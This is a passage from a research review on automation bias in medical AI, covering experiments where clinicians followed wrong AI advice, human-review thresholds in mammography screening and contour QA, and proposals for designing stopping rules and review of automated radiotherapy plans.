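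A physicist then checks the plan. This guards against technical errors but protects less against errors that come from a shared starting point, because the physicist sees the same plan, usually after the physician has approved it. The Essen consensus illustrates the risk, since merging the work of 13 people who had started from the same draft barely reduced the error.

Professional experience may also offer some protection. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine with it recruited online workers who had no stake in the tasks. In Toronto, oncologists became less willing to choose machine-made plans once the patients were real, the opposite of what we would expect if they were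 simply deferring to the machine.

### The missing experiment

Existing studies of plan review can't settle whether the machine's proposal sways the reviewer, because most were designed to compare plans. Boyer-Chammard et al. and Nemoto et al. hid each plan's origin from the reviewers. That is the right way to judge the plans fairly, but it removes any effect of knowing that a machine made a plan.

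*Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment* did the same on a larger scale. Five radiation oncologists and four physicists scored 65 plans for 15 patients without knowing how the plans were made, and named the change they most wanted in each. These requests could be a useful measure of how critically people review, but every reviewer worked under the same conditions, so the study can't show whether a machine's proposal sways them.

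Court and colleagues varied what reviewers saw by adding labels and reference outlines for the margin. But every plan in their test was automated, and they didn't vary how the software reported its goals or when it stopped.

No published experiment on dose-plan review seems to have shown reviewers the same plan under an "AI" label and a "human" label, or with and without its list of passed goals. None seems to have varied the stopping rule and measured what physicians then approved, changed or sent back. Without such experiments, a physician's approval of a plan that stopped at its limit could mean that the list of passed goals swayed them, that they were content with the dose, or that they didn't know a better plan was possible.

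## What have experiments elsewhere in medicine found about automation bias?

Researchers outside radiotherapy have deliberately shown clinicians wrong advice and measured its effect on their decisions, which has not been done for plan review. Many of these experiments use mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), because a biopsy or several years of follow-up can establish whether a woman had cancer.

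### When the AI misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms on their own, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that outlines suspicious regions and scores each one out of 100. The researchers had chosen many cases that the tool got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly flagged. The full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

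When readers used the AI, they made errors of omission on the 14 cancers it missed. Their median sensitivity, the share of these cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

Readers did not do worse when the AI raised false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of those normal mammograms with the AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal case in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI. Only two did so with it, although the AI had outlined three regions. None of these regions scored above 35, and the low scores may have reassured the readers.

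Both changes could partly reflect a general shift towards calling back fewer women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern with AI support, in which sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose by 28% and reading time fell by 38%. In Taib and colleagues' study the unaided round always came first, so anything else that made readers less cautious in the second round would look like an effect of the AI.

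Eye-tracking cameras recorded how the readers searched the images. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, or about 13 pauses instead of 14 in a 30-second reading. On the false alarms, the average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, thinks the reduced search led readers to overlook the cancers. The reduced search may have contributed, but the change is tiny compared with the 32-point loss of sensitivity. Readers could also have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, and an average fixation rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

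An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support*, had a more positive result. It tested 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that the AI improved their accuracy and helped them give more attention to suspicious areas. The two findings are compatible, because AI helps when it draws readers' eyes to the right place but may draw them away from a cancer it leaves unmarked. Taib and colleagues' readers also had little experience of working with AI, and all the suggestions came from one company's product.

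### Wrong advice from a language model

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources, and AI use was optional. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

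Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points for diagnostic reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis.

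No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much worse the flawed advice was than no advice. If a physician would have missed a diagnosis alone and the AI also gets it wrong, the miss widens the gap with the control group, whose AI supplied the right answer, even though the bad advice changed nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, grades evidence from trials without the necessary comparison as a signal that needs further testing. The trial does show that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to flawed advice, but because everyone was trained, it can't show whether the training helped.

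### From 2023 to now

In the best-known experiment in this field, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

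| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns doesn't measure the harm that wrong advice did. The radiologists never graded the mammograms unaided, so the first column probably includes some cases that they got right only because of the suggestion. The two columns also cover different mammograms, and one set may have been harder.

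Later experiments have closed some of these gaps. Taib and colleagues compared the same readers on the same images with and without AI, using mistakes that a real product had made. That comparison matters because cancers that software misses are often hard for people to find too. Even unaided, the readers found only 71% of the cancers the product had missed.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan also included an unaided round. In their 2026 study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had made 30% of the AI's recommendations wrong by one BI-RADS category. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade before deciding, they followed the wrong one in 65 of 180 readings, or 36.1%. That is still a lot, though much less than Dratsch and colleagues' figures might suggest. The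 measures differ, since Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong grade and the Milan group counted only those in which the reader agreed with the AI.

### Do explanations help?

Clinicians might notice an AI's bad reasoning if they could see why it reached its conclusion. The Milan experiment tested this with heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the AI. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the planted errors in 17.8% of readings, about half as often as without them.

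Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, found much less benefit. They asked 457 clinicians across 13 US states what had caused acute respiratory failure in a series of patients. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model reduced the loss to 9.1 points, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

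| | Milan experiment | Jabbour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 breast radiologists | 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| Task | Grade a mammogram | Judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause |
| Wrong advice | One category too high or too low | Predictions from a systematically biased model |
| Explanation | Heatmap, in the last of three rounds | Image-based, for a randomly chosen half |
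| Effect | Wrong advice followed in 36.1% of readings, then 17.8% | Accuracy 11.3 points below baseline, or 9.1 with explanations |

The tasks may account for part of the difference. A breast radiologist can look at the spot a heatmap highlights and judge whether it is suspicious. Highlighting part of a lung is less informative, because pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the same area. The clinicians also had to weigh symptoms and laboratory results, and most were not imaging specialists. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased for some groups of patients, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

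How the researchers produced the errors could matter even more. In Milan, they altered the AI's recommendation after the model had made it. If the heatmap still came from the unaltered model, it might have contradicted the planted grade and revealed the error. A real mistake offers no such clue, because the same faulty process produces both the heatmap and the wrong answer, as presumably happened with Jabbour and colleagues' biased model.

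The Milan radiologists also saw the heatmaps only in the final round, at least a month after their second look at the same 200 mammograms, so practice may have helped them. The odds of following a wrong recommendation were 62% lower with heatmaps in the raw counts, but 44% lower after adjustment in the researchers' statistical model.

Jabbour and colleagues' result is the more reliable of the two, because they assigned explanations at random and had many more participants. But explanations may still help, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit, and a 7.2-point benefit would undo almost two-thirds of the damage. A study of 35 neurosurgeons, reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also found no significant gain from explanations. AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%,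 and adding explanatory heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%.

Explanations may make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and displays passages from guidelines and textbooks as support. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

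In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no passage seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. They did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease but didn't establish the answer. However, the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supportive passages at random, so physicians who already doubted their answer may have judged the passages more generously.

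Pesapane, whose own experiment is the best evidence for heatmaps, is wary of them for a similar reason. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises treating a heatmap as a prompt to look again, since it shows where the model found something but not why.

### Estimates on a scale

Most of these tasks have a short list of possible answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* comes closer to plan review because participants had to estimate a quantity. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. For half of the images in each round, they had only ten seconds per image.

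The AI's influence can be expressed as its weight in the final answer, as with the draft contours in Essen. If a pathologist first said 20% and the AI said 40%, a final answer of 30% means a weight of 0.5. Across all 560 estimates, Rosbach and colleagues found a weight of 0.44 for the AI and 0.55 for the expert's first estimate. Some of the 0.44 may not be due to the AI's influence, because nobody made a second estimate without the AI. The prescription experiment by Niraula and colleagues also lacked this comparison.

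Without a time limit, the AI's advice reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the advice also moved 38 estimates from the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test, to the wrong side, and moved only 29 the other way. So advice can make estimates more accurate on average and still push more of them across a threshold in the wrong direction than in the right one.

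The study's headline 7% rate of automation bias is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right and those the expert had already got wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases in which the expert was right and the AI was wrong.

### What makes people more or less susceptible?

Experience helps protect against automation bias, but more for some kinds of error than others. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations and the most experienced followed 30.0%, but each group had only two people. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience.

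Experience protects most clearly against false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Yet Taib and colleagues' readers were also experienced, and they missed many more cancers when the AI failed to mark them. An expert can inspect a marked spot and reject it, but has to decide to keep searching when nothing is marked.

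The total harm from automation bias is the rate at which the AI gives wrong advice multiplied by the rate at which people follow that advice to a worse decision. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted its error and did worse in 12 of them, which is 10% of the wrong predictions but 0.2% of all readings. In the mammography experiments the AI was wrong in 30% to 47% of cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate, so their results don't show how often automation bias would cause harm in practice. A large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it.

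People may not resist each individual error better when errors are rare. Someone who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row has little reason to check the next one, unlike someone who has seen the AI fail repeatedly. The lung pathology trial and the mammography experiments used different tasks and readers, so comparing their rates can't show whether rarer errors are more persuasive.

Time pressure made pathologists rely on the AI more, and the weight they gave it rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when they had ten seconds. They made 19 harmful changes in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. A countdown only roughly reproduces the pressure of a full clinic, which comes from the number of cases still waiting.

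Effort has a similar effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. They were not clinicians making treatment decisions, but the finding about effort is relevant to a physician who knows that returning a plan will mean another round of planning and review.

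Having clinicians make their own judgement before seeing the AI's is the most commonly proposed safeguard, but the evidence for it is thin. In Milan, radiologists who had already given their own reading still changed a correct grade to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of readings. When they saw the AI's grade first, the rate of going along with a wrong one was 36.1%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest a large benefit. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians had all committed to an answer beforehand, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the assistant contradicted. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

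Pesapane nevertheless advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's. One good reason is that, without a record of that first reading, nobody can tell whether a radiologist independently agreed with the AI or deferred to it.

An experiment by Gaube and colleagues suggests that some automation bias may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* notes that people wrote all of the advice in that experiment, including the advice labelled as coming from an AI.

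### Which of these conditions hold in plan review?

A physician reviewing an automated plan is often short of time, sees output that is usually good, and creates extra work for someone by rejecting it. When a flawed plan passes every goal, its report is more like a mammogram the software left unmarked than a false alarm. Nothing in the report points to the flaw, so experience may protect the physician less than it does against a visibly wrong suggestion. Like the passages in Chanda and colleagues' study, each passed goal can be accurate and relevant without showing that the plan is good.

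The largest difference from radiotherapy plan review is that a diagnosis has a right answer. A woman either has breast cancer or doesn't, so researchers can count how often advice turns a correct reading into an incorrect one. But many dose plans can be acceptable for the same patient. If one spares the bladder a little more and another the rectum, a physician who accepts whichever the software proposes may have made no mistake, and the patient is no worse off if the plans are equally good.

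Some questions about a plan do have right answers. The PTV margin either matches the directive or doesn't, and a target contour missing ten slices is wrong whatever the physician prefers. The diagnostic experiments are a reasonable guide for faults like these. They also apply, though less directly, when another plan would lower an organ's dose without making anything else worse. They are less direct there because the physician doesn't see the better plan, whereas a radiologist has the whole mammogram on the screen, including the cancer the AI missed.

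Plan review also lacks the independent first judgement that a radiologist can make by reading a scan before seeing the AI's output. Physicians don't work out a dose distribution before they open the plan. They do set clinical goals in advance, which is a partial judgement of what the plan should achieve. But the software keeps adjusting the plan until it meets those goals, so comparing the finished plan with them can't reveal a disagreement.

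## How do other medical AI systems decide which cases a person must check?

A physician can't form an independent judgement of every plan, but could spend more time on the plans most likely to be faulty if software picked them out. In other fields of medicine, programs already score each case for how likely it is to contain a problem, and the score determines how closely a person looks. (A planning agent makes much the same decision about its own work when it escalates a case.) The best evidence comes from breast screening, where a trial of more than 100,000 women tested using an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

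### Two thresholds

A system that decides which cases a person must check needs two thresholds. If a case scores below the clearance threshold, the AI's output may be accepted with a light check or none. A person must decide any case that scores above the referral threshold. Cases in between get the usual review. Some systems use the same value for both thresholds.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The developers set the software's clearance threshold to tag about 60% of mammograms as normal, and its referral threshold to trigger an alert on about 1.5%. The alert appears only after a radiologist has judged the mammogram unsuspicious, and it marks a region for a second look. Radiologists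 still read the mammograms tagged as normal.

In the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the software, the alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal. The reading time spent for each cancer found is

T = c / (p × d)

where c is the reading time per case, p is the share of cases with a cancer, and d is the share of those cancers that readers catch. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a normal-tagged mammogram and found one cancer in every 7,745. That is about 84 hours per cancer for one reader, or 168 for two. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving all these mammograms unread would have cut the reading workload by 56.7%. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software.

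Data from Norway show what happens when a threshold moves. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports how an AI system scored 13,896 past mammograms from 1 to 10. They included 949 cancers found at screening and 305 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Suppose a clinic gave a second reader only to mammograms with high scores:

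| Scores that get a second reader | Cancer-free mammograms read twice | Screen-detected cancers left with one reader | Interval cancers left with one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 69 of 949 | 183 of 305 |
| 9–10 | 18% | 41 of 949 | 128 of 305 |
| 8–10 | 27% | 26 of 949 | 109 of 305 |
| 5–10 | 50% | 9 of 949 | 61 of 305 |
| 2–10 | 76% | 3 of 949 | 23 of 305 |

Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 9 doubles the number of second readings and covers 28 more of the screen-detected cancers. Lowering it from 5 to 2 sends another quarter of all mammograms to a second reading but covers only six more of those cancers.

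A single reader would still catch some of the cancers in the third column. Of the 69 in the top row, only 21 had raised suspicion in just one of the two radiologists. If the single reader is equally likely to be either radiologist, they would miss about ten cancers, or 1% of the 949. Double reading had already missed every interval cancer, so a second reader would probably help less with those.

A threshold also depends on the software version. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an older version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. A clinic that updates its software therefore has to check its threshold again.

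### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested the rule in the top row of the table. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, one radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to reveal the marks only at the end of their own reading.

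*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds the counts of interval cancers.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
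| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, but even the upper end is within the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept. The trial is therefore strong evidence that removing the second reader for more than 90% of women did no serious harm, but much weaker evidence that the new method prevents interval cancers.

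The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because finding cancers that would never have caused harm increases it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Standard screening might have found many of the others a round later.

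Removing a reader can't by itself increase detection, so the gain presumably came from the scores and marks. The trial tested the changes together, so their effects can't be separated. Radiologists didn't simply obey the software. They were told to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

An AI risk score can also be used to add checks. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, among women with a negative mammogram whom AI had rated as high risk, those who had an extra MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure" (Hall, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, 2026). Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening, and in November 2026 England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided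 breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Learning when to defer

A risk threshold takes no account of how well a person would do on the same case. If a scan is too blurred for the software, it may be too blurred for the radiologist as well. Learned deferral trains a separate deferral model to compare the two:

1. Collect past cases with the AI's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct one.
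2. Train the deferral model to estimate, for a new case x, how likely the AI and the clinician are to be wrong.
3. Send the case to the clinician if P(AI wrong | x) > P(clinician wrong | x) + c, where c is the cost of the clinician's time, expressed as an error rate.
4. Otherwise, let the AI's answer stand.

If the AI has an 8% chance of error and the clinician has a 5% chance, the case goes to the clinician when c is 2%, because 5% plus 2% is less than 8%. When c is 4%, the sum is 9%, so the AI's answer stands.

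CoDoC, the best-known system of this kind, uses the diagnostic AI's confidence score to decide which cases a person must check. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that in tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis, CoDoC improved specificity and needed fewer human readings than either single or double reading without AI.

Researchers have usually tested learning to defer with simulated clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. When the system chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, accuracy was 92.0%, the same as for the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's suggestions, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a person.

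However, a deferral model given only the type of abnormality, without the X-ray, did equally well. In this dataset, the model had apparently learned which types of finding to assign to whom, rather than which patients were difficult. Sun and colleagues also had to combine the readings of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader, because no radiologist had read enough of the images.

### Uncertain contours

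In selective prediction, a model's answer counts only when its uncertainty is low. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, applied this to contours for prostate radiotherapy. Their model judges whether the contour on each slice of an MRI scan is acceptable or needs revision. It works as follows:

1. Run the model 30 times on the same slice, each time with a random 10% of the units in its final layers switched off, and average the results into one probability p that the contour needs revision.
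2. Convert p into an uncertainty, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%.
3. Sort a set of test cases with known answers from least to most uncertain, and track the share of faulty contours that the model detects as the set grows.
4. Set the threshold at the uncertainty where this share first drops below the clinic's target.
5. For new patients, accept the model's verdict below the threshold and ask a clinician above it.

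For the prostate, a target of 98% gave a threshold of 0.92, so a clinician had to check only slices with p between about 34% and 66%, which were 3.2% of the total. A target of 100% lowered the threshold to 0.11, so a clinician had to check slices with p between about 1.5% and 98.5%, which were 33.9% of the total. In the 31 test patients, the higher target meant checking about 185 more slices to catch roughly four more faulty contours.

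Yan and colleagues created the faults by shifting, enlarging, shrinking or roughening good contours, and half of the test slices were faulty. Real errors may look different, and they are rarer. If one prostate slice in 20 were faulty, only about a quarter of the model's "revision required" verdicts would be right, based on its published error rates.

A clinic could instead fix the review workload and estimate how many errors it would catch. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) evaluates uncertainty maps this way, by how well they point to real errors when reviewers can check only a limited volume.

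An uncertain contour matters only if it affects the dose. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction* (Poel, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines two checks for organs in the brain. One compares the contour with that of an independent model. The other predicts the dose, then enlarges and shrinks the contour to see how much the organ's dose would change. Of 507 deliberately altered contours, 180 were critical by the study's criteria. The system flagged 317 contours, including 173 of the critical ones. Reviewers could skip the other 190, seven of which were critical.

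A case can also go unflagged because the check didn't work. Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, examined 3,968 records from two systems that decide which contours can skip review. In 1,167 of the records, the contouring software had drawn nothing for an organ that was there. Both systems passed all of these empty contours. An empty contour has no dose to measure, and the rules that defined an error counted a missing measurement as no error.

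Empty contours made up about 76% of the contours the systems passed. Sending the empty ones to a person cut the share of contours that could skip review from 38% to 9%. The records included output from early stages of the contouring model's training, so a finished product would probably leave fewer organs blank. A stricter threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. In a separate test, no threshold could stop every contour with missing measurements without also stopping all the others.

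### Do people look less closely at cleared cases?

Flagging some cases implies that the rest are safe. Hernström and colleagues used this effect deliberately in the MASAI trial. They write that they showed radiologists the scores to create a "beneficial bias", which would make radiologists less likely to recall women with low scores and more likely to find cancers in women with high ones. The overall results suggest that this did no net harm, but a low score could still have led a radiologist to overlook a cancer.

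The German study gives a more direct view. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. Normal mammograms may simply be quicker to read, and Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times without the software. They do report what radiologists found in both groups among the mammograms that the software classed as normal:

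| Per 10,000 mammograms the software classed as normal | Read with the software | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsies | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The radiologists who used the software found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the rate in the right-hand column. Fewer cancers would be expected if the tag made them less vigilant, but they also recalled slightly more women, which doesn't fit that explanation. The difference in cancers is on the edge of what chance could produce. The groups also weren't random, because some radiologists looked at the tag before choosing which program to use.

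The best evidence from radiotherapy is an experiment at Skåne University Hospital in Sweden, reported in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025). Four experienced oncologists corrected AI-drawn contours for 35 prostate patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same contours again, this time with a coloured map of the model's uncertainty.

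The map had its clearest effect in the areas where the model was confident. The oncologists made 50% fewer changes to the prostate target there than before, although the researchers had expected the map to draw attention to the uncertain areas. Three of the four also worked faster, by 14% to 33%. One drawback raised in the oncologists' comments was that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region.

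The map always came second, so some of the decline may reflect fatigue or familiarity. The contours were also good to begin with, so many of the abandoned edits may have been unnecessary. Still, the result suggests that marking some areas as doubtful makes people more willing to leave the others unedited. Poel and colleagues did not tell reviewers why a contour was flagged, in case a wrong reason biased them.

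### Would this work for plan review?

Screening programmes can check their thresholds against outcomes. The final results of the MASAI trial appeared about three years after the last woman joined. When a cancer is diagnosed between screening rounds (an interval cancer), radiologists can check whether it was visible on the original mammogram.

Harm from a mediocre radiotherapy plan is harder to trace. Suppose such plans raise the risk of a bowel complication from 10% to 15%, roughly the average excess that Moore and colleagues estimated in their prostate trial. Two-thirds of the patients who have the complication would have had it anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. A large trial could detect the average effect after several years, but it couldn't label individual plans as missed errors, and those labels are needed to set a threshold or train a deferral model.

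Replanning is a quicker test because it shows how much dose a better plan would have avoided. A clinic could base a review threshold on that figure, but it would have to decide how many gray of avoidable dose justify a review. Poel and colleagues note that there is no consensus on acceptable changes in dose, apart from the organ limits.

Lighter review of radiotherapy plans would also differ from lighter review in MASAI, which removed one of two radiologists doing the same job and still had a person read every mammogram. The physician and the physicist who review a plan look for different faults, so neither can replace the other.

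A score may be less trustworthy in radiotherapy planning than in mammography. Mammography software judges an image it didn't create, whereas a planning system that scores its own plan would carry its mistakes into the score. In the test by Court and colleagues, a user had entered the 3 mm margin, so such a system would have no basis for marking that number as uncertain.

A reviewer's response to unflagged plans then becomes important. If software flags a share s of all faulty plans, and reviewers catch a share d₁ of the flagged faults and d₂ of the unflagged ones, the total share caught is

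s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₂

Suppose reviewers catch 67% of faults without flags, as the physicists did in the mock charts, and 90% of those in flagged plans. If the software flags 80% of faulty plans, reviewers will catch at least 72% of all faults, even if they ignore every unflagged plan. If it flags 60%, they must still catch about a third of the unflagged faults to match the original 67%. If the software makes reviewers less vigilant, they will catch fewer of the faults it never flags, such as the wrong margin, than they would have without it.

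## How should the stopping rule and the review be designed together?

A clinic can catch a faulty plan in the planning loop or at review, and the design of one affects the other. A loop that enforces more of what physicians want leaves fewer faults for the reviewer, but the remaining ones are harder to see. The reviewer therefore needs information that the loop hasn't used. Researchers have tested several parts of a combined design, mostly for their effect on dose or error detection. Nobody appears to have tested a stopping rule and a review together, so any combined design is still a proposal.

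### What the loop should do before it submits a plan

The loop should treat hard goals and preferred goals differently. The prostate directive of Court and colleagues separates them, allowing at most 3% of the rectum to receive 60 Gy but preferring 1%. If the code requires both figures to pass, the loop may use up every round on a preference when a patient's rectum touches the target. If the code contains only the 3% limit, the loop can stop there in patients who could easily have reached 1%. With separate lists, the loop can require the hard goals, work on the preferred ones while they still improve, and report any that it missed. Many clinics write their goals in two tiers, but how separating them in the loop affects reviewers is untested.

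If a loop stops on a predicted dose, the guard band below each organ limit should depend on how far off the predictions were in the clinic's own patients. A small sample leaves that error uncertain. If a clinic tests a model on 25 patients and finds a standard deviation of 1.5 Gy, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 1.2 to 2.1 Gy, assuming normally distributed errors. The guard band for a single check should therefore be between 1.9 and 3.4 Gy, and the upper figure is the cautious choice until the clinic has more data.

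Regulatory clearance doesn't supply this number. The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), has cleared Dose+, which predicts doses for prostate cancer patients. In tests on 25 and 27 patients, one of the manufacturer's criteria was that an organ's mean dose should differ by no more than 10 Gy. Dose+ passed, and its typical errors may be much smaller, but such a loose criterion can't justify a guard band of 2 or 3 Gy. Dose+ is also meant to give planners extra information, which is less demanding than deciding when a planning loop should end. Basing the band on measured error is statistically sound, but it is still only a proposal for planning loops.

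The plan should pass on a full dose calculation before submission, whatever the loop uses to search, because plans can fail on a finer grid, as the two Christchurch plans did. The FDA (2023) clearance for the RPA, MD Anderson's automated planner, requires clinics to import every plan into their own treatment planning system and calculate the final dose there. The software should then score the goals again using that dose. Otherwise the reviewer could be looking at a dose from one calculation and a list of passes from another.

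After the first pass, the loop should run a few more rounds with tighter organ objectives while still meeting every hard goal. There is good evidence, including the Ethos study, that these extra rounds improve the dose, but it is less clear when to stop. One option is to stop when a round lowers no organ's dose by more than 0.5 Gy, or when a time limit is reached, and to record the gain from each round for the reviewer. The 0.5 Gy threshold is arbitrary, and each clinic would have to choose its own.

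### When the loop should give up

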